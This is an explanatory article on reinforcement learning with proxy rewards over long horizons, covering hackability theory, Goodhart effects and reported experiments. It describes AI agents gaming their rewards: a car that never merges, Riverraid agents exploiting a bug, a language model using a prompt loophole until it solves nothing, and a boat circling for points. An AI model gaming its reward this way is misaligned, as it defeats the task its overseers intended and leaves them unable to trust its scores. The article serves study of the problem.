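# Reinforcement-learning agents with under-specified rewards over long horizons, and how to tell where a policy is heading

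## Rewards, policies and horizons

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a system learns to make sequences of decisions by trial and error, without being shown correct answers. The system acts, its surroundings change, and it receives a numerical score for the result. A training algorithm then adjusts the system to make behavior that scored well more likely. Engineers have trained programs this way to play games, steer robots and pick videos for viewers, and since 2022 developers have applied the method at scale to large language models. The score rarely covers everything the designers want. What it leaves out may not matter over a handful of decisions, but it can decide the outcome over thousands, and the people in charge may have no easy way to tell beforehand where the system is heading.

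The same few terms describe all these systems. Gilbert, Dean and colleagues (2022), in *Choices, Risks, and Reward Reports*, explain them through an imaginary video app. A video starts when someone opens the app, and the next one starts when the viewer swipes to skip or watches to the end. The agent is the software that picks the next video, and the environment is everything it acts on, including the viewer. The state is everything about the present that affects what can happen next. The app has only a partial view of the state, which is its record of what this person watched and skipped. The state also includes things missing from that record, such as whether the viewer is tired or meant to be asleep an hour ago. Each choice of video is an action, and each action is followed by a reward, which is a single number. For the app, a natural choice of reward is the time the person spent watching.

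A policy is the rule that turns situations into actions. In *Statistical Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2026), Chen, Chi and colleagues write it as π(a | s), the probability of choosing action a in state s. A programmer could write such a rule by hand, such as one that shows recent videos on whichever topic the viewer most often watches to the end. Gilbert and colleagues point out that the viewer may get bored of the topic and will never discover others. With reinforcement learning, the designers fix only the reward and the general form of the rule, usually a neural network. The algorithm finds the rest by recommending videos and measuring how long people watch, so no person writes the finished rule. The designers' intentions therefore reach the policy mainly through the reward.

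A trajectory is the full sequence of states, actions and rewards from one run of the agent. A rollout is a trajectory that someone produces on purpose, in the real environment or in a simulation, to see what a policy does. The same policy yields a different trajectory for every viewer, and often for the same viewer on different days.

### Return and the effective horizon

Training does not aim at the next reward alone. It aims at the return, the sum of the rewards along the trajectory, in which later rewards usually count for less:

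G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

Here r₀ is the reward for the first action, r₁ for the next, and so on. Each step of delay multiplies a reward's weight by the discount factor γ (gamma), a number between 0 and 1. *Examining average and discounted reward optimality criteria in reinforcement learning*, a 2021 review, lists the usual reasons for discounting, including that the near future is more certain than the far future, that money now is worth more than money later, and that a process may stop at any time for outside reasons. Discounting also keeps the total finite. If each reward lies between 0 and 1, an endless undiscounted sum can grow without limit, but the discounted sum can never exceed 1 + γ + γ² + …, which equals 1/(1−γ).

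The quantity 1/(1−γ) is the effective horizon, roughly the number of steps ahead that still matter to the agent. It is 10 steps for γ = 0.9, 100 for γ = 0.99 and 1,000 for γ = 0.999. *Information-Theoretic Methods for Planning and Learning in Partially Observable Markov Decision Processes* (2016) gives another way to arrive at the same figure, in which the process has a fixed chance of 1−γ of ending at each step, or 1% for γ = 0.99. If so, a reward t steps away arrives with probability γᵗ, which is exactly its discounted weight, and the process lasts 1/(1−γ) steps on average.

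| γ | Effective horizon | Steps until a reward counts half | Steps that hold 99% of the total weight | Weight of a reward 100 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 7 | 44 | 0.003% |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 | 37% |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 | 90% |

The effective horizon is only a rule of thumb, since more than a third of the total weight lies beyond it. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses a stricter measure, the number of steps that covers all but a chosen small share of the weight. The fourth column applies this measure with a share of 1%. By that standard, rewards more than 400 steps away still matter to an agent with an effective horizon of 100 steps.

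The value of γ alone does not fix a length of time either, because the designers also choose what counts as a step. If the app makes 20 recommendations a day to one person and each recommendation is a step, γ = 0.99 corresponds to five days and γ = 0.999 to fifty. A one-year horizon would require a γ of about 0.99986. If a step is a whole day, γ = 0.99 corresponds to 100 days.

### Value, and where a policy spends its time

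The value function gives the return to expect from a given starting point:

V^π(s) = E[ r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + … | s₀ = s ]

In words, the value of state s under policy π is the average return from starting in s and following π, taken over all chance outcomes (E stands for that average). Unlike reward, which scores a single moment, value covers the future that follows. *Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) lists confusing the two first among its practical pitfalls. If a lurid video keeps someone watching for its full ten minutes but annoys them enough to delete the app, the reward is ten minutes and the value of the next state is close to zero.

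Value compresses the future into one number. The state distribution, also called the occupancy measure, keeps more of it by recording how much of its time a policy spends in each situation:

d^π(s) = (1−γ) × [ P(s₀ = s) + γP(s₁ = s) + γ²P(s₂ = s) + … ]

P(s₁ = s) is the probability that the agent is in state s after one step, P(s₂ = s) after two, and so on. The formula adds up these probabilities using the same discount weights as the return, and the factor 1−γ makes the results sum to one across all states. *The Geometry of Nonlinear Reinforcement Learning* (2025) describes the result as relative frequencies of visits, discounted by how far in the future they lie. The undiscounted version is the share of steps spent in each state over a very long run.

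The state distribution is the most direct description of where a policy leads. The policy itself gives the action for each state, but which states come up also depends on the environment. *Predicting Future Actions of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Chung, Niekum and Krueger, 2024) notes that even someone with full access to a policy cannot compute its future actions directly, because the future states are unknown. The state distribution combines all the trajectories the policy could follow in its environment, weighted by their probability, rather than showing just one.

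The distribution also separates what happens from how it is scored. *Reward is enough for convex MDPs* (2021) sets out the well-known result that a policy's expected score is the sum, over all state-action pairs, of the reward for each pair times the share of time the policy spends on it. (With the normalised formula above, the sum must also be multiplied by 1/(1−γ), as in *Optimistic Planning by Regularized Dynamic Programming* (2023).) The shares are the same whichever reward is used for scoring, so someone who knows them can score the policy by the training reward and then by any other standard, including one nobody had thought of during training. The distribution loses the order of events, so a bad month at the end can look the same as bad days scattered through the year. A real app also has far too many states to list, so people have to estimate the distribution from logs and rollouts.

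### One recommendation and a year of them

Watch time is a proxy reward, meaning the reward the agent trains on. The true reward would measure everything the designers want, but it is usually unavailable during training. Gilbert and colleagues observe that people presumably do not use a social network to maximise their time on it, and that enjoyment of a video is hard to measure. Watch time is a sensible proxy because people tend to keep watching what they like, but it is under-specified. It leaves out whether viewers were later glad they watched, and an hour watched instead of sleeping counts as a success. Researchers call it reward hacking when an agent gains proxy reward in a way that lowers the true reward or defeats the purpose of the task.

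A check on single recommendations may pick up little of this, as an invented example shows. Suppose a viewer is either casual, and stops when they mean to, or stuck, and keeps watching past that point. Under policy A, each recommendation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a casual viewer stuck. Under policy B, the chance is 1 in 10,000. Under both, each recommendation has a 1 in 1,000 chance of making a stuck viewer casual again. A reviewer comparing individual recommendations would have to notice a difference of 9 in 10,000, and every recommended video might be harmless in itself.

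A viewer who gets 20 recommendations a day gets 7,300 a year. In the long run, a viewer is stuck half the time under policy A and about 9% of the time under policy B. If a casual viewer watches five minutes per recommendation and a stuck viewer watches eight, A averages 6.5 minutes and B about 5.3, so training on watch time favours A. If the true reward is +1 for a recommendation to a casual viewer and −1 for one to a stuck viewer, A averages zero and B about 0.8, so the true reward favours B even though the state distributions are the same.

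The results also depend on the horizon of the measurement. For a viewer who starts out casual, the discounted state distribution under policy A puts less than 1% of its weight on the stuck state when γ = 0.9, about 8% when γ = 0.99 and 33% when γ = 0.999. A short enough horizon makes the problem almost invisible, even though the policy and the viewer are the same. Judging a policy over a year therefore requires a measurement that gives weight to the whole year, whatever γ the training used.

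### Three kinds of drift

Drift is a gradual departure from what the designers intended. It can happen in three places, and a check that catches it in one may miss it in another.

Behavior can drift within a single run even though the policy stays the same. An evening on a video app might begin with cooking videos and end with crash diets, with each video a reasonable choice after the one before. Language models can drift simply because they forget instructions. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) reports that the company's models were worse at remembering instructions on long rollouts.

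The policy itself changes during training. If the app retrains every night on the day's viewing, the version running in June is not the one a reviewer approved in January. Gilbert and colleagues ask who is responsible when someone starts watching violent extremist videos and the system learns to offer more of them. Freezing the policy stops this kind of drift but has no effect on the other two.

Drift can also occur in the people or the world that the policy acts on. Video makers who depend on recommendations may turn to outrage and conspiracy because such material holds attention, which changes the videos that even an unchanged policy can choose from. The white paper uses the word drift only for this case, and gives the example of smart thermostats, which could change both what people consider a comfortable home and the load on a region's electricity supply. A test on last year's logs will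 not detect these changes.

The boundaries between these kinds of change are not sharp. Whether a viewer's slide from casual to stuck counts as part of the run or as a change in the world depends on whether the designers include viewing habits in the state. The changes also affect one another, since the altered viewers and videos supply the data for the next round of training.

### Language models as agents

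A large language model can be described in the same terms because it produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (Yang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) treats the prompt plus the text so far as the state, the next token as the action, and the model itself as the policy. The reward is typically zero until the end of the response, when the model receives a single score.

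The main change since 2022 is that trajectories have become longer. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026) divides the history into three overlapping phases. At first, developers trained a separate model to predict which answers people prefer and used its scores to reward responses of around 500 tokens. Then they began to reward correct answers to mathematical and similar problems, and models learned to write out long reasoning before answering, sometimes more than 30,000 tokens. Since 2024, they have increasingly trained models as agents that browse the web, run code and use other software. These runs commonly take from 10 to more than 100 turns, each consisting of a model response and the environment's reaction, and often total several hundred thousand tokens. *Kimi K2* (2025), the technical report on a Chinese open-weight model, describes a training stage of this kind that uses both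 real and synthetic environments.

In these tasks, treating a whole turn as the action is often more natural. *A Practitioner's Guide to Multi-turn Agentic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) gives the example of a text game in which the model writes "go south" and the game responds that the model is now in front of a garden. The response describes only part of the game's state, just as a command's output describes only part of what is on a computer. The reward still usually comes only at the end. Zhang notes that simple methods then spread it evenly, so one wrong step on turn 3 gets the same blame as dozens of correct steps after it.

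Developers commonly set γ to 1 for language models. The formula 1/(1−γ) then has no finite value, and the horizon is the maximum length allowed for the run. In *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a γ slightly below 1 led models to reach correct answers in fewer tokens at about the same accuracy, while heavier discounting shortened answers but made them less accurate. Rohin Shah, a safety researcher at Google DeepMind, told the careers organisation 80,000 Hours in June 2026 that developers might train over "a week or a month at most", not over trajectories of a year.

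*T1* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that the Chinese company Tencent trained to carry out jobs by typing commands into a real computer terminal, with more than 300 tool calls in the longest runs. One job is to search hundreds of past versions of a program for the change that introduced a fault, repair the fault and prove that the repair works. When a run ends, a checking program that the model never sees runs a list of tests. The developers first rewarded the model only when it passed every test, and it never improved beyond its starting level. They then rewarded the number of tests passed, and the share of tasks it solved on a separate benchmark rose from 49.4% to 64.0%.

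The number of tests passed is a proxy reward, like watch time. It covers only what whoever wrote the tests thought to check. The developers acknowledge that such a reward could be "farmed rather than earned". They removed tasks whose tests were too weak to show that the job was done, and watched for trajectories that kept getting longer.

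## How an omission in the reward turns into a loss

Tencent's developers feared that their model might exploit its test-based reward, yet training on that reward raised its score on a separate benchmark. A proxy reward can be open to exploitation and still lead to real improvement. A policy that can barely do its task has many ways to improve, most of which raise both the proxy reward and the true reward. An omission starts to matter when those easy gains run out, because the agent can then raise its proxy reward only by worsening something the reward leaves out. How soon that happens depends on how thoroughly training searches for better policies. Researchers call the strength of this search optimisation power or optimisation pressure, and it increases with a larger network, longer training or finer control over actions.

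### When a proxy is safe to optimise

In 2022, Skalse, Howe and colleagues, in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of a proxy that could go wrong. Two reward functions are hackable if some pair of policies π and π′ exists that they rank in opposite orders:

J₁(π) < J₁(π′) and J₂(π) > J₂(π′)

J₁(π) and J₂(π) are the average returns of policy π under two rewards, here the proxy and the true reward. The rewards are hackable if switching from one policy to another can raise J₁ while lowering J₂. If no pair of policies allows this, the rewards are unhackable, and a change of policy that raises the proxy return never lowers the true return. In the invented video app, watch time favors policy A and the true reward favors policy B, so the two rewards are hackable.

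Suppose a cleaning robot chooses which rooms to clean, and its owner values a clean attic, bedroom and kitchen at 1 point each. A proxy that counts only the attic and the bedroom is unhackable, because no choice that scores higher on the proxy is worse for the owner. A proxy that counts only the attic is hackable, because it ranks a clean attic above a clean bedroom and kitchen together. A proxy can also fail by ignoring differences in importance. If the attic is worth 1 point, the bedroom 1.5 and the kitchen 2, a proxy that gives each room 1 point is still unhackable. But if the kitchen is worth 3, the same proxy wrongly ranks the attic and bedroom (worth 2.5 together) above the kitchen alone. Roughly, designers can leave details out as long as the omitted details together matter no more than any single detail they keep.

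Even the safe cases are safe only if the robot either always cleans a given room or never does. Suppose it can also clean a room with some probability, and the proxy again counts only the attic and the bedroom. If the robot cleans just the attic, 60% of the time, it averages 0.6 on both the proxy and the owner's true reward. If it always cleans the kitchen and cleans the bedroom half the time, it averages 0.5 on the proxy but 1.5 on the true reward, so the proxy ranks the worse plan higher.

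Skalse and colleagues proved that, in any environment with finitely many states and actions, two rewards are unhackable over the set of all policies, including those that randomise, only if they rank every policy identically or one of them rates all policies the same. The proof relies on the fact that a policy's return is a weighted sum of the time it spends on each state and action, with the rewards as weights. These times can be treated as the coordinates of a point, and each reward as a direction in which the return rises. Unless two rewards point in exactly the same direction, some small step raises the return under one and lowers it under the other. A policy that can adjust its probabilities freely can take that step.

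The result also holds when we consider only policies within any fixed distance of the best proxy return, or only policies that are nearly deterministic. Safe proxies that differ from the true reward do exist for any finite set of policies that includes at least two that behave differently. This leaves designers to either restrict the policies an agent can adopt or limit how hard training optimises.

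The definition is strict, and in the paper's words, "hackability is far from a guarantee of hacking". A single pair of policies is enough to make a pair of rewards hackable, even if the difference is tiny or training would never find either policy. One of those policies can even have low proxy reward and very high true reward. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes could solve climate change instead, but it is very unlikely to do so, and its failure to do so is no cause for concern. The theorem therefore shows that a loss is nearly always possible, but not how likely or how large it is.

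### What happens to whatever the reward omits

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines the size of the loss. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and always prefers more of each, but limited resources force trade-offs between them. The person gives an agent a proxy that covers only some of the attributes, and the agent keeps changing the world to increase the proxy. Each attribute has a minimum value.

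Their first theorem is that if this process converges, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If one were still above that value, the agent could raise its score by reducing it a little further and spending the freed resources on an attribute that the proxy counts. This happens even if the agent has no hostility toward the omitted attributes, as long as it can use the resources that sustain them.

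A small example shows why the damage comes late. The true utility is √a + √b, the budget is a + b ≤ 100, and the proxy counts only a. Initially, a = b = 25, so half the budget is unspent. We assume the agent spends this half on a before it takes anything from b. The last column of the table uses logarithms instead of square roots.

| Stage | a | b | √a + √b | ln a + ln b |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 25 | 25 | 10.0 | 6.4 |
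| Spare budget used up | 75 | 25 | 13.7 | 7.5 |
| b partly stripped | 90 | 10 | 12.6 | 6.8 |
| b nearly gone | 99 | 1 | 10.9 | 4.6 |
| b almost zero | 99.99 | 0.01 | 10.1 | 0.0 |
| Limit | 100 | 0 | 10.0 | falls without limit |

The proxy rises throughout, from 25 to 100. True utility rises with it while some of the budget is unused, and a supervisor who checked at that stage would find the proxy working well. After that, each unit added to a must come from b. At a = 75 and b = 25, moving one unit from b to a adds about 0.06 to the square root of a and subtracts 0.10 from the square root of b, and the net loss grows with each further unit.

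With square roots, the person ends up as well off as they started, because losing all of b lowers their utility by only a finite amount, but with logarithms the loss has no limit. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem shows that the loss can become arbitrarily large for every incomplete proxy if, loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. The floor of at least one omitted attribute must also be low enough for a disaster to occur before the agent reaches it. Diminishing returns typically produce such a situation. As the agent produces more of what the proxy counts, each extra unit is worth less to the person or is harder to produce, while the omitted attributes become scarcer and more valuable.

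The paper's example is a recommender system whose designers value ad revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being. True utility is the sum of the four, and their squares can add up to at most 100. Revenue is easy to measure, engagement quality and diversity are harder, and well-being is much harder still. The designers include only revenue and engagement quality in the proxy. The best balance gives each attribute 5 points, for a total of 20. If no attribute can fall below zero, fully optimising the proxy gives revenue and engagement quality about 7.1 each and the other two nothing, for a total of 14.1. Choosing a different pair for the proxy only changes which two attributes go to zero.

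Two changes to the set-up remove the guarantee of a loss. The first requires the agent to leave the omitted attributes exactly as they were, so every gain in a suitable proxy is also a true gain. In the square-root example, the agent would hold b at 25 and stop at a utility of 13.7. The second lets the person replace the proxy as the world changes, so that it always covers what matters most at the margin. Once a reached 75, the person would switch the proxy to b, and the agent would move back toward the best point, a = b = 50, where utility is 14.1. Replacing the proxy works only if the agent wastes no resources, changes the world slowly compared with the person's reactions, and does not interfere with the replacement.

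The model is abstract. It specifies no learning algorithm and assumes that the agent eventually maximizes the proxy score. The meta-review on NeurIPS's page for *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (2020) records a concern about how well the results apply to current real-world settings. Experiments with trained agents are a better guide to those settings.

### Nine flawed rewards in four simulations

Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt (2022), in *The Effects of Reward Misspecification*, trained agents on deliberately flawed proxies and scored them by a separate true reward. They used a traffic simulator, a blood sugar simulator for type 1 diabetes, the Atari game Riverraid, and an epidemic model based on data from Austin, Texas. They sorted their nine proxies into three kinds. A misweighted proxy covers the right things but gives them the wrong importance. A proxy with the wrong concept measures a substitute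 for what matters, or leaves out part of what matters. A proxy with the wrong scope measures the right thing over too small an area or too short a period.

| Simulation | True reward | Flaw in the proxy | Kind of flaw | True reward fell? | Sudden change? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic | Short commutes, little acceleration | Acceleration counts too little | Weighting | No | No |
| Traffic | Same | Lane changes count too little | Weighting | Yes | Yes |
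| Traffic | Same | Average speed replaces commute time | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Traffic | Same | Speed measured only near the merge | Scope | Yes | Yes |
| Epidemic | Low health, economic and political costs | Health counts too little | Weighting | No | No |
| Epidemic | Same | Political cost left out | Concept | Yes | Yes |
| Riverraid | Points with smooth movement | Smoothness counts too little | Weighting | No | No |
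| Riverraid | Game score | Penalty for shooting | Concept | No | No |
| Blood sugar | Low cost of treatment | Health risk replaces cost | Concept | Yes | No |

The main experiment varied the size of the agent's neural network by a factor of 100 to 10,000, depending on the simulation. In five of the nine cases, larger networks earned more proxy reward but less true reward. This happened with only one of the four misweighted proxies, but with four of the other five. That fits the theory, since an attribute with too little weight still has some protection that an omitted one lacks, but nine hand-made cases are too few to establish a rule.

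The clearest case involves cars joining a highway. The agent controls a car on the ramp, and simulated human drivers control the rest. The designers want short commutes and use the average speed of all cars as a proxy. Small networks learn to merge, which slows the highway traffic slightly. Larger networks learn to stop the car on the ramp and never merge. The average speed is then higher, because one stopped car lowers it less than slowing the many cars on the highway does, but the people in the stopped car never get to work.

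In the epidemic simulation, larger networks tightened social distancing before many people were visibly ill. That kept both intensive-care use and the average level of restrictions low, but the true reward also includes a penalty for the political backlash from restricting people who see no reason for it. In the diabetes case, larger networks lowered the risk of dangerously low blood sugar by giving more insulin. At $1,350 per emergency visit and $0.32 per unit of insulin, the safer treatment cost more overall, which is a loss only for a patient who puts cost first.

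The flaw in Riverraid, by contrast, mostly did no harm. The proxy rewarded the agent for surviving while shooting as little as possible. Larger networks flew better, survived longer and passed more checkpoints, which also raised the game score. But some agents found a bug that held the plane still at the start of the level while the simulation kept running, so they survived without playing.

Pan and colleagues also increased optimisation power in other ways. In Riverraid, they trained agents for longer on a proxy reward that gave too little weight to smooth movement. The true reward first rose and then fell, although network size had made no difference for that proxy. Letting the traffic agent choose its acceleration more precisely left the proxy reward roughly unchanged and lowered the true reward. More accurate information about infections had a similar but weaker effect.

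In four of the five harmful cases, the agent behaved acceptably below a certain network size, but above it the agent adopted a different strategy and the true reward dropped sharply. A developer who extrapolated from tests of smaller models would have had little warning, so the researchers also proposed a task for detecting such policies by comparing them with a trusted one.

### Why the true reward turns down

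*Goodhart's law* is the informal principle that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning* (Karwowski, Bai and colleagues, 2023) derives it from the same geometry as the hackability theorem. The possible distributions of time over state-action pairs form a solid with flat faces, because no share of time can be negative and the environment limits which states can follow which. Training moves the policy roughly in the direction that raises the proxy reward fastest. Inside the solid, this also raises the true reward, as long as the angle between the two rewards is less than 90 degrees. When the policy reaches a face, it slides along the face in whatever direction still raises the proxy, which may lower the true reward.

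A plot of the budget example can illustrate this, with a on the horizontal axis and b on the vertical. The true reward now has to be a weighted sum, as returns are in reinforcement learning. The proxy is still a, so the agent moves right from (25, 25) until it reaches the budget line at (75, 25), then follows the line down to (100, 0).

| True reward | Angle to the proxy | At the start | At the budget line | At the end |
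|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2a + b | 27° | 75 | 175 | 200 |
| a + 2b | 63° | 75 | 125 | 100 |

Both true rewards rise on the first stretch, so the agent's behaviour there is no evidence of which one applies. They separate only at the boundary. There, the true reward falls if its direction is more than 45 degrees from the proxy's on the side of b. In this drawing, 45 degrees is the angle between the proxy's direction and the perpendicular to the budget line. Real problems have many faces, and the true reward may start to fall at each one the policy reaches. Karwowski and colleagues prove that, on the steepest path, the proxy gains less per unit of movement after each turn, which makes a fall in the true reward more likely the longer optimisation continues.

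They tested this on 30,400 combinations of small artificial environments, rewards and settings, including grids, trees and randomly generated worlds of up to 512 states. They created each series of proxies by gradually blending a true reward with a second, random one. In 19.3% of cases, the true reward first rose and then fell as optimisation grew stronger. This figure comes from random rewards in toy environments, so it does not estimate how often real systems fail. The comparisons within the experiment are more informative. The further a proxy was from the true reward, the larger the drop and the earlier the turning point. The number of states made no clear difference. The average drop increased slightly with γ, from about 0.3% of the possible range at the shortest horizons to about 1% at the longest.

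The geometry also suggests when to stop. Suppose the designers know that the true reward lies within some angle θ of the proxy. They can then measure how much proxy reward the policy gains for each unit by which its state distribution moves, and stop when the gain falls below

sin(θ) × (the gain per unit when moving straight along the proxy)

In the drawing, the agent gains 1 per unit on the first stretch and about 0.71 per unit along the budget line. For θ = 63°, the threshold is 0.89, so the rule stops the agent at the line and avoids the fall from 125 to 100. For θ = 27°, the threshold is 0.45, so the agent may continue.

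The rule prevented every drop in the experiments, but it can give up a lot of true reward because it has to stop as soon as any possible true reward within the angle might fall, even if most would still rise. If the designers allow for 63 degrees and the true reward turns out to be 2a + b, they stop at 175 and forgo the last 25 points. Average losses of true reward ranged from about 10% in random worlds to about 44% in a grid with a cliff along one edge. In the random worlds, the typical loss was close to zero, but a minority of large losses raised the average. The rule also needs an estimate of the state distribution, which is noisy and takes a lot of resources to obtain in a large environment. Most importantly, it needs a correct value of θ, and it may offer no protection if the designers think their proxy is better than it is.

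### The same curve in language models

For language models, the proxy is often the score from a reward model, a separate model of people's preferences. The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (Wang, Tian and colleagues, 2026) describes the reward model as a compressed version of what people want, in which good and bad answers can receive the same score. For example, human raters find complex answers hard to judge and tend to prefer longer ones, so the reward model learns to favor length and gives concision too little weight. Singhal and colleagues, whose work the survey summarises, found that answers grew steadily longer during training and that much of the measured improvement came from length.

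The survey also collects measurements of how the gap between proxy and true reward grows. Gao and colleagues found that it widens with optimisation along a predictable curve. According to Karwowski and colleagues, that work also showed that true reward declined more gently with larger reward models and more training data. Rafailov and colleagues found the same pattern in methods that train directly on people's preferences without a separate reward model, sometimes before the model had finished one pass through its training data. Quality can also fall without any change to the language model, when a developer generates many answers and keeps the one with the highest score. Khalaf and colleagues showed that for a broad class of such methods, quality must eventually fall as the selection becomes stronger.

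Updating the proxy works in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory but has helped less here. Wolf and colleagues found that retraining the reward model on fresh human feedback slows the decline, but each round brings a smaller improvement than the last.

Deng, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Directional Alignment Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, recorded both the proxy reward and the true reward while training a model with 3 billion parameters on about 24,000 mathematics problems. The prompts contained a loophole that let the model earn the proxy reward without solving the problem. The researchers measured the true reward on problems without the loophole. With ordinary training, the proxy reward approached its plateau of about 0.9 within about 50 steps. The true reward rose to a peak of 0.505, fell to 0.190 after one pass through the data, and reached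 zero after two, when the model solved none of the test problems.

Two standard techniques for stabilising training raised the true reward after one pass to 0.39 and 0.44, but with both it still fell to zero after two. The researchers' own method lets the network change only in directions it took during a short period of training without the loophole, and it kept the true reward at 0.51 or higher after two passes. The model was small and the loophole was deliberate and easy to find, so the speed of the collapse may not carry over to other systems. The result does show that a model that has learned the real task can lose that ability once a shortcut earns more reward.

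### Is a well-correlated proxy good enough?

A proxy may not need to be perfect if it closely tracks the goal, and some evidence supports this. In the experiments of Pan and colleagues, the proxies most strongly correlated with the true reward caused no reward hacking, and the one with a negative correlation caused the most. In toy environments, closer proxies failed less often, and those that failed did so later. Skalse and colleagues themselves observed in 2022 that developers had usually avoided reward hacking in practice by taking some care.

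Reward hacking occurred even when the proxy and true rewards were positively correlated. Pan and colleagues measured the correlation over 30 rollouts of the same policy, once near the start of training and once when the proxy reward was at its highest. It was lower in the trained policies but generally still high. Because the correlation compares runs of one policy and not the different policies that training might find, a change of strategy can lower the true reward in every run while the better runs still score higher on both measures. Laidlaw and colleagues therefore built a training method that keeps the policy close to a reference policy, where the correlation is known.

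A more accurate reward model does not necessarily solve the problem either. Wang and colleagues report that reward models that reason before giving a score outperformed simpler ones on test data, but the advantage shrank, and often reversed, when developers trained a language model against them.

Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2025), in *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends*, constructed a case in which an almost perfect proxy leads to the worst possible policy. The agent starts in an ordinary state, where the reward is zero. It can try to reach an intermediate state, where it loses 1 point per step. From there it can stay indefinitely or move on to the goal, where it receives a large reward and then returns to the ordinary state. The agent is like a commuter who endures an unpleasant train ride to reach a place they love.

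Suppose the goal gives 20 points and each attempt to leave the ordinary state succeeds 1 time in 100. A full cycle then takes 102 steps on average and earns 19 points, or about 0.19 per step. Now suppose the proxy is correct except in the intermediate state, where it gives 1 point instead of −1. Completing the cycle earns about 0.21 proxy points per step, while staying in the intermediate state earns 1. An agent that maximises the proxy therefore goes to the intermediate state and stays there. Its true reward is −1 per step, the lowest any policy can get.

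The correlation between this proxy and the true reward across the three states is above 0.99, whether or not the states are weighted by the time the best policy spends in each. Geometrically, the two rewards point only about 5 degrees apart. The true reward collapses because the goal is so hard to revisit that the set of possible state distributions is nearly flat, and a slight tilt of the reward is enough to send the agent to the opposite corner. The same tilt would do no harm if the agent could reach the goal easily, so no fixed level of correlation is safe in every environment.

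Designers often make this kind of error because they reward intermediate steps to speed up learning. It can also arise when a system learns its reward from human choices. Someone who picks vegetables over ice cream may like vegetables, or may dislike them and want to be healthy. A system that doesn't distinguish these motives will treat eating vegetables as a goal in itself. Marklund and colleagues prove that if people judge short clips of behavior partly by how promising the final situation looks, a common reward-learning method will treat that promise as a reward. In their three-state example, the learned reward again produces the worst policy if the payoff at the goal is large enough.

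Their theorem about small errors covers only this example. They expect similar failures wherever an agent can rarely reach high-reward states but can linger in the low-reward states that lead to them, and they leave a general proof to future work. Not every reward for partial progress creates that opportunity. Tencent's model receives credit for each test passed, but only once, at the end of the run, so it gains nothing by lingering halfway through the job.

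## Why a longer horizon changes what the agent does

Staying near a small, recurring reward is worthwhile only if the agent's horizon is long enough to count many of the repeats. Changing the discount factor can therefore change which policy is best, even when the reward function and environment stay the same.

An invented boat race shows how. Finishing takes 10 steps, pays 100 points and ends the run. The boat can also circle past a target that pays 10 points every 10 steps, for ever. The designers want it to finish. The return from finishing is 100γ¹⁰, and the return from circling is

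10γ¹⁰ + 10γ²⁰ + 10γ³⁰ + … = 10γ¹⁰ / (1 − γ¹⁰)

| γ | Effective horizon | Return from finishing | Return from circling | Better policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 50 | 81.7 | 44.7 | Finish |
| 0.99 | 100 | 90.4 | 94.6 | Circle |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 99.0 | 994.5 | Circle |

Circling is worth more than finishing when γ is above about 0.9895, where 1 − γ¹⁰ equals 10/100. The effective horizon there is about 95 steps, close to the 100 steps in which ten laps earn as much as the prize. A larger prize only raises the threshold. If finishing earned 1,000 points, circling would still be worth more above γ ≈ 0.9990, an effective horizon of about 1,000 steps.

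Once circling is better, the boat never finishes. Each lap returns it to where it started, so if one lap is worthwhile, the next is too. With a time limit, the boat may still finish. When γ = 1 and episodes are capped at 300 steps, a kind of setting common for language models, its best plan is to circle 29 times and then finish, which earns 390 points. With a cap of 15 steps, it has no time for a lap before the finish, so it heads straight there. A designer who trained it only on races this short would never see it circle.

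The race is an example of a general result, restated in *Blackwell optimality in risk-sensitive stochastic control* (2026). In problems with finitely many states and actions, the range of discount factors from 0 to 1 divides into a finite number of intervals, each with its own best policy. A policy is called Blackwell optimal if it stays best as the discount factor γ approaches 1.

Suppose the race also has a target one step from the start that gives 60 points and wrecks the boat. Hitting the target is then the best policy when γ is below about 0.945, finishing the race as intended is best from there to 0.9895, and circling is best above that. A designer who shortens the horizon to stop the circling, as in myopic training, may therefore get an agent that wrecks the boat instead. There is a similar trade-off in language models. *Learning to Reason Efficiently with Discounted Reinforcement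 Learning* shows that a low γ can favor a shorter answer over one more likely to be correct.

Knowing which policy is best at two horizons is not enough to know which is best between them. *Reducing Blackwell and Average Optimality to Discounted MDPs* (2023) constructs a problem in which one policy is best at some discount factor γ, is no longer best at a higher γ, and is best again at a still higher one.

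### Agents that loop for reward

OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing video game. The game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not directly for progress around the course. The researchers had assumed that the score would reflect what most people would see as the aim, finishing the race quickly. Instead, the agent found a lagoon where it could turn in a large circle and knock over three targets, timing its movement to reach them just as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but still scored 20% more on average than human players.

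The post doesn't give a discount factor, so we can't tell from it whether the boat would have raced if the agent had a shorter horizon. The loop does require some foresight, because an agent has reason to stay in the lagoon only if it gives weight to the reward it will get when the targets reappear.

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) described a similar loop almost two decades earlier in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*. Their agent had to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded it for riding toward the goal and did not penalize it for riding away. It rode in circles with a radius of 20 to 50 metres around the starting point, collecting reward on the part of each circle that headed toward the goal.

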